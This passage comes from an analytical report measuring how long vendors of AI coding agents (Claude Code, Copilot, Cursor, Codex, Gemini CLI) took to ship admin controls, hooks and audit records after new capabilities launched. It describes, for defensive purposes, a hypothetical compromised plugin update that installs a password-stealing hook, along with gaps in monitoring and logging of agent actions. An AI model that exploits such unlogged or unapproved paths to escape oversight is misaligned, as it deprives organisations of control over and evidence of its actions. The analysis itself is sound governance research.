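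Anthropic was quicker with skills. It introduced them in October 2025 and added organisation-wide management on 18 December, 48 to 78 days later. A directory of skills built by partner companies opened the same day, so organisations had the management tools from the directory's launch.

Anthropic says it released Cowork's plugin marketplace and admin controls together on 24 February 2026. Measured from the marketplace's release, the controls had no lag. If some people could install plugins in Cowork earlier, the lag was at most 43 days, because Cowork entered preview on 12 January. After the release, administrators could manage Cowork's plugins but still couldn't retrieve its sessions centrally.

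Cursor also began with a public marketplace, in early 2026, and added team marketplaces later. The public marketplace helps developers find plugins from anywhere, while a team marketplace lets a company offer its own selection. To limit developers to that selection, the company also needs a rule against other sources. Similarly, `extraKnownMarketplaces` in Copilot does little to restrict anyone without `strictKnownMarketplaces`.

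### An approved source can publish a bad update

Suppose the company approves a supplier's marketplace on Monday after reading every file in the `deploy-helper` plugin. On Thursday an attacker takes over the supplier's account and adds a hook that copies passwords from the developer's machine. The marketplace's address hasn't changed, so the plugin still passes the company's rule. Clients that update plugins automatically then install the new hook without anyone approving it.

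Automatic updates are common enough to make this a practical concern. GitHub says Copilot CLI updates plugins from its built-in marketplace at the start of each session in a trusted folder, unless the user turns updates off. VS Code had automatic updates 99 days before companies could restrict plugin sources. VS Code asks users to confirm that they trust a marketplace when they first use it, but Microsoft's *Agent plugins in VS Code* warns that this doesn't replace reviewing each plugin or its "future updates".

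Pinning ties the installation to a chosen version. In GitHub's settings, an administrator can add a `ref` to a marketplace's source, which names a branch, a tag or a commit in its repository. These differ a good deal in strength:

- A branch is a line of development that moves forward with each change, so pinning to one still lets updates in.
- A tag is a label such as `v1.2`. It normally stays put, but someone who controls the repository can move it.
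- A commit identifier is computed from the contents, so different files have a different identifier.

Only pinning to a commit would have reliably kept out Thursday's hook. That pin covers the marketplace's repository, but any plugins the catalogue lists from elsewhere need their own pins. Even when a plugin is pinned, an MCP server whose start command specifies the `latest` version will fetch new code. A pinned plugin also gets no security fixes until an administrator reviews the new version and updates the pin, so a company that pins everything has to do this regularly.

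Pinning also can't help if the pinned version is already malicious. Detecting that requires a person or program to examine the plugin's contents. On 6 August 2026, Anthropic released a beta for Enterprise plans that scans third-party skills and plugins for malicious content when someone uploads or edits them. Administrators have to turn it on. The beta arrived 163 days after Cowork's marketplace.

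| Problem | Approved sources | Pinned commit | Scan on upload or edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer tries a stranger's plugin | Blocks it | Doesn't help | Helps only if somebody uploads the plugin |
| An approved source publishes a malicious update | Lets it in | Keeps the old version | May catch it if the update triggers a scan |
| The approved version was malicious from the start | Lets it in | Keeps the malicious version | May catch it |
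| A remote MCP server changes what its tools do | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

The last problem remains because the plugin contains only the remote server's address, and the server's owner can change the program at that address without changing any of the plugin's files. Detecting such a change requires a control that acts during the session, such as a blocking hook.

Anthropic's scan presumably doesn't cover plugins that developers install in Claude Code straight from a Git repository, because developers don't upload those plugins to Anthropic. That makes 163 days a fairer figure than the 301 days since Claude Code's plugins launched, but the lower figure doesn't mean that plugins installed this way are now scanned.

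On 25 September, Anthropic opened a portal where outside developers submit plugins to its directory and track their review. The review is Anthropic's own safeguard, and companies that use the plugins can't set its standards. In late November, GitHub's managed settings had no option for scanning plugins.

### Did later launches do better?

If vendors learn from one launch to the next, later plugin systems should get their controls sooner. Six launches have dates good enough for a rough comparison:

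| Launch | Control for organisations | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude skills, October 2025 | Organisation-wide management | 48 to 78 |
| Claude Code plugins, 9 October 2025 | Blocked marketplaces | At most about 218 |
| Copilot CLI plugins, by 24 January 2026 | Approved sources | At least 152 |
| Cowork marketplace, 24 February 2026 | Admin controls | 0 |
| VS Code plugins, 4 March 2026 | Approved sources | 113 |
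| Agent Plugins 1.0 in Copilot, 12 August 2026 | Existing plugin settings | 0 |

Both zeros are in the second half of the table, but this is only weak evidence of improvement. If launch order had no effect, two zeros among six launches would both land in the last three about one time in five. The launches also aren't independent, since they come from two groups of closely related products, and the controls aren't equivalent.

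GitHub's lag was shorter for VS Code than for Copilot CLI only because VS Code's plugins launched later. Both products got the restriction on plugin sources on the same day. VS Code's plugins launched in March without the restriction, which suggests that GitHub had not learned from the CLI's launch in January.

GitHub also had at least some months to learn from Anthropic's Claude Code plugins before its own plugins left preview. It uses several of the same setting names, including `enabledPlugins` and `extraKnownMarketplaces`. It seems to have followed Anthropic's design without shipping the controls alongside the plugins.

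The August launch of Copilot's support for Agent Plugins 1.0 is the best evidence of improvement, because companies' existing plugin rules applied from the first day without a new policy. GitHub had introduced the source restriction 48 days earlier, so companies that had already configured it were protected before the new format arrived. Cowork may have benefited similarly from being built on Claude Code.

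This kind of improvement depends on the new capability fitting an existing category. Agent Plugins 1.0 was a new format for something GitHub could already restrict. Claude Code's mods fit less well because Claude can write one during a session, leaving no marketplace for a company to approve or block.

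## How often controls came late across the cases

Of the 42 controls whose order is known, vendors shipped 32 after the first preview of the capability they govern, six on the same day and four before it. Most of the late ones are detailed rules, blocking hooks or records of what agents did. Switches that turn a whole capability on or off were usually ready by the first preview.

### The dated pairs

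Each pair below matches one capability with one control that gave customers a new power over it. The list leaves out repairs, fail-closed options, finer versions of existing controls, telemetry sent from laptops, and controls without a usable date, such as Cowork's off-switch.

GitHub announced the agent fields in its audit log on 28 October 2025, at least 160 days after the cloud agent's preview. Anthropic had skills working in Claude Code by 16 October 2025, and organisation-wide management of them followed 63 to 78 days after their launch.

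The last column uses four marks:

- P: the control itself first shipped as a preview or beta.
- C: it left out some client, plan, machine or activity.
- D: the pair is doubtful, because a date is only a limit or rests on an inference.
- M: the control was still missing at the last check.

A dash means that no date of general availability (GA) is known, and a question mark means that the order is unclear.

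| Capability, first release | Control, release | Kind | Days from preview | Days from GA | Days from access for organisations | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot app, by early June 2026 | Existing Copilot CLI switch | Switch | Before | Before | Before | |
| Record & Replay in Codex, June 2026 | Existing Computer Use switch | Switch | Before | – | Before | |
| Claude agent in Copilot for JetBrains, 22 June 2026 | Existing switch for preview features | Switch | Before | – | Before | C |
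| Agent mode in VS Code, 3 Apr 2025 | Device policy, same day | Switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | C |
| Copilot cloud agent, by 21 May 2025 | Off-by-default policy, same day | Switch | 0 | – | 0 | C |
| Write tools in Microsoft 365 connector, 7 July 2026 | Administrator's consent, same day | Switch | 0 | – | 0 | |
| Cursor Remote Control, 6 Oct 2026 | Administrator's setting, same day | Switch | 0 | – | 0 | C |
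| Claude for Chrome, 26 Aug 2025 | Switch and site lists, 18 Dec 2025 | Switch | 114 | −251 | 0 | C |
| Agent mode in VS Code, 3 Apr 2025 | Account-level switch, 3 Nov 2025 | Switch | 214 | 214 | 214 | |
| Cursor's Yolo Mode, 17 Dec 2024 | Central switch, by about 30 July 2025 | Switch | ≤225 | – | ≤225 | D |
| Copilot CLI, Sept 2025 | Off-by-default policy, by 25 Feb 2026 | Switch | ? | ≤0 | ? | D |
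| Agent Plugins 1.0 in Copilot, 12 Aug 2026 | Approved plugin sources, 25 June 2026 | Rules | −48 | – | −48 | P |
| Cowork plugin marketplace, 24 Feb 2026 | Admin controls, same day | Rules | 0 | – | 0 | |
| Cursor live apps, 5 Nov 2026 | Review rules and removal, same day | Rules | 0 | – | 0 | |
| Claude Code's sandbox, 20 Oct 2025 | Policy lock, 30 Oct 2025 | Rules | 10 | – | 10 | |
| Copilot app, by early June 2026 | Managed settings, 27 July 2026 | Rules | About 50 | ≥26 | ≥26 | |
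| Claude skills, by 16 Oct 2025 | Organisation-wide management, 18 Dec 2025 | Rules | 63–78 | – | 63–78 | |
| VS Code plugins, 4 Mar 2026 | Approved sources, 25 June 2026 | Rules | 113 | – | 113 | P |
| Copilot CLI plugins, by 24 Jan 2026 | Approved sources, 25 June 2026 | Rules | ≥152 | 120 | ≥120 | P |
| Copilot CLI, Sept 2025 | MCP allowlist, 23 Mar 2026 | Rules | ≥174 | 26 | ≥26 | |
| Claude Code, Feb 2025 | Managed settings file, by 28 July 2025 | Rules | ≤177 | ≤67 | ≤177 | D |
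| MCP in Claude Code, by 2 Apr 2025 | Allowlist and denylist, 17 Oct 2025 | Rules | ≥198 | 148 | ≥198 | C |
| Claude Code plugins, 9 Oct 2025 | Blocked marketplaces, by mid-May 2026 | Rules | ≤218 | – | ≤218 | D |
| MCP in VS Code, 3 Apr 2025 | Allowlist, 18 Nov 2025 | Rules | 229 | 127 | 229 | P, C |
| Copilot CLI, Sept 2025 | Lock on approval prompts, 17 June 2026 | Rules | ≥260 | 112 | ≥112 | |
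| Claude Code, Feb 2025 | Central delivery of settings, 12 Dec 2025 | Rules | ≥287 | 204 | ≥287 | D |
| Codex CLI, 16 Apr 2025 | Enforced settings, by Jan 2026 | Rules | ≤290 | – | ≤290 | D |
| Copilot cloud agent, by 21 May 2025 | Organisation-wide firewall rules, Apr 2026 | Rules | ≥315 | – | ≥315 | |
| Cursor's Yolo Mode, 17 Dec 2024 | Team-wide sandbox rules, 29 Oct 2025 | Rules | 316 | – | 316 | C |
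| Cursor's agent, 24 Nov 2024 | Central distribution of hooks, 29 Oct 2025 | Rules | 339 | – | 339 | C |
| Codex CLI, 16 Apr 2025 | Settings from OpenAI's server, by 11 May 2026 | Rules | ≤390 | – | ≤390 | D |
| Claude Code, Feb 2025 | Required version range, 4 June 2026 | Rules | ≥461 | 378 | ≥461 | |
| Copilot CLI, Sept 2025 | Content exclusions, missing in Aug 2026 | Rules | ≥305 | ≥157 | ≥157 | M |
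| Claude for Chrome, 26 Aug 2025 | Zero data retention, missing on 1 Nov 2026 | Rules | ≥432 | ≥67 | ≥318 | M |
| Copilot CLI, Sept 2025 | Blocking hooks, by 25 Feb 2026 | Hook | ? | ≤0 | ? | D |
| Claude Code, Feb 2025 | Blocking hooks, 30 June 2025 | Hook | ≥122 | 39 | ≥122 | C |
| Cowork, 12 Jan 2026 | Inference hooks, 5 Aug 2026 | Hook | 205 | 118 | 174–201 | P |
| Gemini CLI, 25 June 2025 | Hooks, late Jan 2026 | Hook | ≤220 | – | ≤220 | D |
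| Cursor's agent, 24 Nov 2024 | Hooks, by Oct 2025 | Hook | About 310 | – | About 310 | P |
| Codex CLI, 16 Apr 2025 | Hook for shell commands, Mar 2026 | Hook | 328–348 | – | 328–348 | P, C |
| Cursor's Grok Bot, 1 Sept 2026 | Action Recording, by 15 Sept 2026 | Record | About 14 | – | About 14 | D |
| Copilot cloud agent, by 21 May 2025 | Agent fields in audit log, 28 Oct 2025 | Record | ≥160 | – | ≥160 | P, C |
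| Cowork, 12 Jan 2026 | Session records, July–Aug 2026 | Record | 176–211 | 89–124 | 145–207 | P, C |
| Codex CLI, 16 Apr 2025 | Usage logs, 11 Dec 2025 | Record | 239 | – | 239 | C |
| Cursor cloud agents, 10 May 2025 | Export of conversations, by 23 Sept 2026 | Record | ≤501 | ≤476 | ≤501 | D |
| Claude Code, Feb 2025 | Session records, July–Aug 2026 | Record | 494–556 | 411–446 | 494–556 | P, C |
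| Cursor's agent in the editor, 24 Nov 2024 | Central record of commands, missing in Nov 2026 | Record | >700 | – | >700 | M |

The list excludes changes to the MCP specification and sandboxes that users can turn off. Including them would not change the overall pattern much, because some came at launch and others came months later.

### Switches were on time, rules were not

The medians below measure lags from the first preview and cover only controls that have shipped. The calculation uses the midpoint when a lag is a range, and the limit when only a limit is known. The records include exports from vendors' servers as well as formal audit logs, because there are too few audit logs to summarise alone.

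| Kind | Controls | Early or same day | Median lag | Range | Median without the longest | Median without doubtful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All admin controls | 31 | 10 | 152 | Before release to 461 | 133 | 71 |
| Admin switches | 10 | 7 | 0 | Before release to 225 | 0 | 0 |
| Admin rules | 21 | 3 | 198 | −48 to 461 | 188 | 163 |
| Blocking hooks | 5 | 0 | 220 | 122 to 348 | 213 | 258 |
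| Records of agents | 6 | 0 | 216 | 14 to 556 | 194 | 216 |

The median delay for all admin controls is unstable. It drops from 152 days to 71 when the six doubtful pairs are removed, because all six are late and the ten early or same-day controls remain. It also describes neither switches nor rules well, because it falls in the gap between them. The median for switches is zero in every version, while the median for rules stays above five months.

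On the first day, a company could often refuse a new agent altogether, but it usually had to wait about half a year before it could allow the agent under its own conditions. The split between switches and rules is only a tentative explanation, because it came from these same cases and needs testing on others.

In all four cases where the control came first, an older control happened to cover the new feature. No vendor had built one specially.

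Counting the two missing admin controls as having longer lags than any that shipped raises the median lag for admin controls from 152 days to 174. Counting Cursor's missing record of editor commands the same way raises the median for records from 216 days to 239.

The nine doubtful pairs affect the overall count less than they affect the medians. Without them, 23 of 33 controls came late. If all nine controls had arrived on the first day, 23 of 42 would still be late. Dropping the longest lag, for Claude Code's session records, leaves 31 of 41 controls late.

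### Changing the starting point

Only 22 of the 47 pairs have a known general availability date, so different ways of measuring the delay can be compared fairly only on those 22.

| Starting point | Before | Same day | After | Missing | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First preview, all 47 pairs | 4 | 6 | 32 | 3 | 2 |
| First access for organisations, all 47 | 4 | 7 | 31 | 3 | 2 |
| First preview, 22 pairs with a GA date | 1 | 1 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
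| General availability, same 22 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 2 | 0 |

Claude for Chrome is the only control that switches from late to on time. Counting from general availability also settles the two unclear cases, both in Copilot CLI, which had its switch and hooks by then. (They appear under "same day" but may have come earlier.)

In this sample, the choice of clock rarely changes whether a control counts as late, but it has a much larger effect on the length of the delay. For the 18 shipped controls with a lag on all three clocks, the median is about 196 days from first preview, 177 from access for organisations and 115 from general availability. A vendor could therefore make its delay look more than two months shorter by counting from general availability instead of first preview.

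### What this sample can support

These cases show that controls have come late at several companies and that this has happened with all three kinds of control. They can't show what share of new capabilities lack controls at launch, because they aren't a random sample. Many were included because a delay made them interesting, and some where controls came on time were included as counterexamples.

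The 42 controls are also far from independent observations. Anthropic and GitHub supplied 28 of them, while Google supplied one. GitHub's list of approved plugin sources appears three times, each time paired with a different capability. Five rows use Claude Code's preview date, so an error in that date would affect all five.

Separate companies also copy each other. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven agents and found that OpenAI's Codex had copied Claude Code's names for hook events almost word for word. Codex could also import Claude Code's sessions and settings. A delay at OpenAI still affects its customers, but it isn't independent evidence of how long a company takes to invent hooks from scratch.

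Changelogs introduce errors in both directions. They seldom mention that a new feature lacks a control, so the count omits some missing controls. GitHub (2026) gave a rare warning on 22 June, when it added Claude as an agent in JetBrains editors. It said that all file edits and tool calls ran with automatic approval and that configurable permissions were "coming in a future release". Administrators could keep the agent off, but they couldn't require approval for its actions.

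Controls that ship on time are also easy to miss, but for a different reason, because they may get only half a line in the release notes. For example, Anthropic's release notes for its desktop app introduced a beta Chat tab together with the managed setting that controls it. These cases don't reliably show which error is larger.

The apparent improvement over time has a similar problem. Of the 14 shipped controls for capabilities first released in 2026, eight shipped before the capability or on the same day, compared with two of the 28 for older capabilities. But a feature released in August 2026 can't yet have a control that comes 300 days late, and if its control is still missing and nobody has noticed, the feature doesn't appear in the data at all.

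### A fairer sample

A better study would take every new capability from a fixed period, whether or not anybody had complained about it. January to June 2025 would work well, because each capability from those months has now been out for more than 500 days. The work could go like this:

1. List every new capability in the chosen products that can read data, run something or contact another system.
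2. Write down which controls a company would need for each one, before looking up whether they exist.
3. Have two people do this separately and measure how often they agree.
4. Search for each control up to the same age, such as 500 days after the capability's first release.
5. Keep controls that never arrived in the results as missing.

The result would be the share of capabilities with a switch, a rule, a hook and a record on the first day, after 30 days, and so on up to day 500. Without equal follow-up, the newest features would look best. A second window, January to June 2026, would already allow about 150 days of follow-up for every capability, enough to check whether same-day controls have become more common.

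*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) already provides part of the raw list of releases. It counts 1,911 stable releases of five agents before 25 August 2026, including 494 of Claude Code, 175 of Codex and 192 of Gemini CLI. The researchers tried to run each release and capture the first request it sent to its main model, and succeeded with 1,886. Their data show when the agents' built-in instructions and tool definitions changed, but not when admin controls did, so they are evidence about the timing of a different feature.

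Their list would need additions because it omits Copilot and Cursor, and because changes to a vendor's online admin page can't be seen in installable packages. The labelling would also take judgment. When two of the researchers sorted pieces of instruction text into categories, their agreement was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Deciding whether a feature needs an admin control is probably harder.

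The study would need a category for controls that a developer has refused to build. Pi, an open-source agent in Barbaste and colleagues' comparison, has no built-in sandbox because its developers think a partial one would give users false confidence.

### What independent studies measured

Barbaste and colleagues come closest to measuring timing. They compared copies of eight agents from April 2026 with the July versions. They describe hooks as distinctive of Claude Code in April and present in nine of eleven agents by July.

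Release dates contradict the first half of that, because Gemini CLI and Codex both had hooks before April. The July group also included three agents new to the study, so some of the increase comes from a larger sample. Two snapshots can show that a feature spread, but not the day it arrived. The researchers warn that feature lists go out of date within weeks.

Such lists can easily disagree. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a July comparison of five agents, describes Codex's hooks as limited and lacking a comprehensive system, while Barbaste and colleagues list ten hook events in Codex. The two studies may have examined different versions or applied different standards. The July comparison records only what is present, and reports 11 types of hook event in Gemini CLI and 12 in Qwen Code, which is derived from Gemini CLI.

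*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on the quality of controls. It examined 3,864 bug reports from Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI that had been closed by 12 December 2025. It classed 66 of them (1.7%) as security bugs and, in a separate breakdown by cause, attributed 160 (4.1%) to permissions and security.

In 133 of those 160 reports, the cause was insufficient privileges or a platform restriction that blocked an action. These figures don't show that excessive strictness is the more common fault, since users are less likely to report a silent failure. The study can't reveal late controls either, because the researchers kept only bugs and excluded feature requests, where customers would normally ask for a missing control.

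*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 kinds of public information about each of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Nine agents had documented sandboxing or similar isolation, and 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

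The index includes Claude Code but excludes agents made only for coding, such as GitHub Copilot. It covers what developers had documented on one date, so an empty entry can mean that a control was either absent or undocumented. Comparing it with the 2024 edition wouldn't reliably show how late controls came, because the researchers changed both the selection rules and the questions. They already record each agent's release date, so later editions could measure the lag directly if they also recorded the date of each control.

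Any such measurement would need repeating. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that agents leave in public GitHub code, and they warn that the data are partial, differ between products and change quickly. Some of those traces are configuration files showing which actions developers let an agent take without asking. These files could show how people use permissions in public projects, but researchers normally can't see a company's managed settings.

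## Why the gap arises

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that companies often ship insecure software because doing so is profitable. In software markets, a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy costs far more to make than the rest, and customers lose money by switching. These features all reward the company that reaches the market first, so Anderson considered the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many of these markets.

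The paper also explains why security can stay weak after the first release. A platform needs outside programmers to build on it, and compulsory security makes their work harder. Vendors therefore leave it out or make it easy to bypass, leaving users to deal with the consequences.

MCP fits this second argument well. Two of its creators told the podcast Latent Space that they had tried from the beginning to make servers as easy as possible to build, and that a first server took 100 or 200 lines of code. The argument about switching costs fits less well. OpenAI copied the names of Claude Code's hook events and let Codex import its settings, and several vendors now share a plugin format. Anderson expected challengers to lower switching costs this way, but customers who can leave easily can also punish a vendor for missing controls.

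In April 2025, JPMorganChase's chief information security officer, Opet (2025), also blamed "fierce competition" for vendors putting new features ahead of security. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, Opet asked for secure default settings and for controls that customers could manage themselves. The letter is about online software in general, and Opet was writing as a customer who wanted better products. It shows that a very large buyer had noticed the problem, but it gives no figures on how common the problem was.

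Racing to market is a hard explanation to test because any late control fits it. Anderson also makes a more specific point, that buyers often can't tell a secure product from an insecure one. A company trying out an agent can quickly see whether it has an off-switch, but must read much more closely to discover that the audit log leaves out the agent's commands, as Cursor's did. A vendor in a hurry would therefore build switches first and leave detailed rules and records for later, which is roughly what happened. But switches are also easier to build, so they might have come first anyway.

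The remaining explanations make predictions that the dates can contradict:

| Explanation | Reasoning | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Market order | Individuals adopt first and organisations pay later | Controls arrive when the product opens to organisations |
| Design stability | A rule needs a settled feature to govern | Controls arrive at general availability or soon after |
| Architecture | Work on a user's machine leaves no central record | Hosted agents get logs sooner than local ones |
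| More clients | Someone must connect each new client to the old policies | Coverage gaps keep recurring |
| Demand and incidents | Vendors respond to requests and public failures | Controls follow soon after either |
| Speed | Frequent releases leave less time to prepare controls | Lags grow as releases become more frequent |

### When organisations become customers

Anthropic added Claude Code to its plans for individuals before its plans for organizations, which fits market order. Anthropic's release notes date the preview to 24 February 2025. By 4 June, subscribers to both individual plans could use the agent. Anthropic added it to the Team and Enterprise plans on 20 August, 177 days after the preview. Because the preview began on 24 February, the minimum lags counted from 28 February are all four days too short.

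The same day, Anthropic announced managed policy settings for tool permissions, file access and MCP server configurations, along with spending limits, usage analytics and the Compliance API. Controls for desktop extensions followed a day later. Similarly, administrators got a switch for the Chrome extension on the day Team and Enterprise customers got access to it.

Anthropic may have built the controls because it was about to sell to organisations, or it may have delayed the sale until the controls were ready. The managed settings file existed by 28 July, at least 23 days before the business launch, which fits either explanation.

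The fit gets worse after the launch. Organisations waited another 58 days for the MCP allowlist, another 114 days for central delivery of settings, and 321 to 356 days for session records.

Market order explains GitHub less well, because organisations were already using Copilot when agent mode reached VS Code. If the explanation held, the account-level switch for organisations should have arrived with agent mode, but it came 214 days later. In 31 of the 47 dated pairs of a capability and a control, the control came after organisations got access. Market order helps explain why a first batch of controls often accompanies a business launch, but most of the detailed rules came later than it predicts.

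### Waiting for the design to settle

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex best supports the design-stability explanation. It entered research preview in May 2025 and became generally available on 6 October. That day, 128 to 158 days after the preview began, OpenAI announced new admin tools in *Codex is now generally available* (2025), including environment controls, monitoring and analytics dashboards. OpenAI wrote that administrators now had "more visibility and control", which suggests they'd had some before.

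Claude for Chrome helps distinguish this explanation from market order, because organisations got access long before general availability in August 2026. If Anthropic had been waiting for a stable design, the switch and site lists should have come around general availability. They came 251 days earlier, when organisations got access to the beta. Anthropic's policy lock for the command sandbox is another counterexample, since it shipped when the sandbox was only ten days old.

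Most controls with a known date came after general availability, but nearly every explanation of late controls predicts that. The design-stability explanation would have more support if controls clustered shortly after general availability, but the median gap was about 115 days.

General availability may also be a poor sign that a design has settled. Anthropic's changelog listed 735 changes in August 2026, 15 months after Claude Code became generally available. A vendor that waited for this product to stop changing would never write any rules for it. The stability of the particular thing being controlled matters more. An on/off switch needs only the feature's name, while a rule about shell commands depends on which tools can run them.

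### Local agents and hosted ones

If records are missing mainly because agents run on developers' computers, each vendor should have logged its hosted agents first. GitHub and Cursor both fit this pattern. GitHub's audit log identified its cloud agent's actions in October 2025, but almost a year later its session records still left out agents on developers' computers. Cursor's enterprise customers could export cloud agents' conversations by September 2026, but in November they still had no central record of commands run in the editor.

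In the summer of 2026, Anthropic introduced session records for Claude Code's terminal client and the desktop app, but not for Claude Code on the web, which Anthropic hosts itself. Customers had been able to use the web version for at least 260 days by then. The same release did cover Cowork on the web, so hosting alone doesn't explain the omission.

Work done locally can still have a central record. Anthropic describes each session record as a "server-hosted transcript", even for the terminal client. When commands run on a laptop, their output usually goes to the model on the vendor's servers, so the vendor already handles much of what a log would contain. Storing that material and making it searchable takes extra work, and some customers would rather the vendor kept nothing.

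*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), a paper on weaknesses that don't get an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes missing records as a broader problem. One of its six recurring patterns is an agent that can act without leaving evidence of who was responsible, which the paper says happens across hosts, services, connectors and agent types. The patterns come from field observations and existing guidance, so they can't show how often local work is the cause, but laptops are clearly only part of the problem.

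### Every client needs connecting

Coverage gaps recurred much as the "more clients" explanation predicts. GitHub extended its MCP allowlist to one client at a time, and Cursor's central hooks reached its terminal client months after the editor. Anthropic's changelog records several similar repairs in the autumn of 2026:

- On 9 October, companies that route Claude Code through Anthropic's gateway software could apply their terminal policies in the desktop app's Code tab too.
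- On 14 October, Anthropic made the Code tab apply managed settings with another kind of gateway login.
- On 23 October, Enterprise owners could control access to cloud sessions and Remote Control by role. Cloud sessions had been available for at least 368 days.

This is the best-supported explanation, but it only accounts for existing rules that miss a new client. It can't explain why the first version of a rule shipped late. These gaps are also avoidable. The Copilot app used the CLI's on/off switch from the start, so a company's block on the CLI also applied to the app until GitHub separated the two.

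GitHub made that separation at customers' request, which shows a drawback of inheriting old controls. A shared switch prevents a gap at launch, but customers must accept or refuse both clients together. As customers ask for more separate controls, the vendor has to build and maintain more connections.

### Requests from customers

What organisations requested most was sometimes the agent itself. TechRadar's *Anthropic is adding Claude Code to business plans* reports that, according to Anthropic, access to Claude Code was enterprise customers' most requested feature. Customers who badly want a capability may accept it with fewer controls, so demand can lengthen the delay before controls ship as well as shorten it.

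Vendors sometimes improved existing controls quickly after users asked. OpenAI extended Codex's hooks to cover file edits 20 days after a user reported the omission. Users who asked for new controls waited longer. The wait for hooks was under five months at Anthropic and up to about seven at Google. Pricing can also outweigh demand. Cursor kept enforcement only on its Enterprise plan, although smaller customers had asked for it.

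Public trackers record only some of this demand. GitHub credits its new Copilot app policy to private conversations, so nobody outside the company can tell how long customers had been asking for it. Large customers probably make many of their requests privately. The measured gap between a request and the release of a control may therefore be shorter than the real one, especially for controls that only large organisations need.

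### Did security failures bring controls forward?

In Anthropic's changelog, two failures look connected to later controls. The command sandbox shipped 25 days after the second of two security fixes to permission checks in September 2025. It would be a sensible response because it doesn't rely on a command's text.

But 25 days is a short time to build and test a sandbox for two operating systems, so Anthropic had probably started earlier. The failures could still have led Anthropic to speed up the work. The changelog doesn't link the failures to the sandbox or record when work on it began.

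The date of a control can be even more misleading. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic fixed hooks that rely on a model's judgment, because some had allowed actions they should have blocked. The same day, 465 days after hooks first shipped, it added an option for ordinary hook scripts to fail closed. The shared date is not enough to conclude that the fault prompted the option. Anthropic must have been working on the option before the fix came out, though it may have known about the fault for some time.

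Anthropic had repaired these flaws, and the changelog doesn't record whether anyone exploited them. Attacks that harm customers could have a stronger effect. Opet writes that JPMorganChase's suppliers had several incidents over three years, and that the bank responded by isolating some of the compromised suppliers. A vendor that risks losing a customer like this has a good reason to act quickly, but Opet doesn't describe what the suppliers changed afterwards.

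Codex and Gemini CLI would allow a better test because their code is public. A researcher could compare the date of an incident with the date when code for each control was first proposed. For example, an OpenAI engineer proposed the first Codex hooks on 2 March 2026, so an incident on 5 March could not have been their original cause. Private planning could have started earlier, so this method can rule out an incident as the cause more easily than it can confirm one.

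### More releases, but no clear trend in the lag

Claude Code's changelog shows how often Anthropic released new versions:

| Month | Versions |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 13 |
| June 2025 | 24 |
| July 2025 | 23 |
| August 2025 | 19 |
| September 2025 | 15 |
| October 2025 | 20 |
| November 2025 | 18 |
| December 2025 | 17 |
| January 2026 | 26 |
| August 2026 | 28 |
| October 2026 | At least 23 |

The figure for August 2026 comes from *Claude Code Release Pulse* (AR, 2026), which counted 385 versions and 5,132 changelog items. The average was about 19 versions a month from May to December 2025 and about 26 a month in the three months counted in 2026.

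AR counted 56 changes in April 2025 and 735 in August 2026. The number of releases grew much less, from 10 to 28, excluding 17 April versions that share one date, on which Anthropic apparently filled in the changelog's earlier history. AR included those 17 and concluded that the number of releases had hardly changed.

Some of the growth in items may come from more thorough record-keeping, since early entries were often just "various bug fixes". New features also make up a smaller share of items than before. AR found that 41% of items began with "added" in July 2025, compared with 6% to 10% by mid-2026. If that range held in August, roughly 44 to 74 items that month were additions, including some controls.

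Lags did not clearly grow with this activity, though features released in 2026 are too recent to have the longest lags. Anthropic published more than 110 versions of Claude Code between recording MCP setup commands in April 2025 and adding the allowlist in October, so finished controls were not simply waiting for the next release.

VS Code offers a cleaner before-and-after comparison because it moved from monthly to weekly updates with version 1.111 in March 2026, as Thurrott's *Visual Studio Code Moves to a Weekly Update Schedule* (2026) reported. It was still releasing weekly in late November, according to Microsoft's *VS Code Blog*. Weekly releases can shorten the wait for a finished control by about three weeks at most. Companies still waited 113 days for a way to restrict plugin sources, despite around 15 weekly releases in that time.

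Under the new monthly schedule, the account-level switch for agent mode took 214 days to ship and the MCP allowlist took 229. The plugin rule shipped faster, but three controls for three different features are too few to show that the new schedule was the reason.

Frequent releases don't force a vendor to ship new capabilities and restrictions separately. GitHub (2026) announced Autopilot, in which agents approve their own actions, alongside a choice of permission levels for each session. Neowin's *Microsoft updates VS Code to 1.118* describes one weekly update that added both remote control of Copilot CLI and stricter AI policies for enterprises. However, users rather than admins choose the permission levels, and the enterprise policies may not apply to remote control.

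A control can ship alongside a new capability and still be late for an older one. In the last monthly release, GitHub (2026) listed both hooks that can block commands and a shortcut for approving every action automatically. The hooks were on time for the shortcut but possibly very late for agent mode, which had shipped 335 days earlier.

AR suspects that agents now write much of Claude Code. If so, coding a control may now be quick, and most of the time may go to agreeing on what it should do, which faster programming wouldn't shorten much.

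### Are vendors right to wait?

GitHub's wish to avoid disruption explains why it left agent mode on by default, but not why it took seven months to add a switch. If GitHub had released the switch with agent mode and set it to "Enabled", developers would have noticed no difference and administrators could have turned agent mode off from the first day.

GitHub also argues that existing controls cover some of the risk. Developers using the Copilot app submit their changes as pull requests, so the usual reviews and audit history apply. These controls help with code that is about to be merged into a project, but a reviewer can't undo a command that has already deleted files on a laptop or sent data to an outside server.

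MCP's creators give a better defence of waiting. They told Latent Space that features are easy to add to a protocol but hard to remove, because removal breaks the products that depend on them, so they wanted to see practical examples of a problem before adding a permanent solution. When the interviewer suggested finer permissions, such as access to only some of a user's emails, they asked for a case that the existing design couldn't handle. They also had no ready answer to how users could tell which servers were safe.

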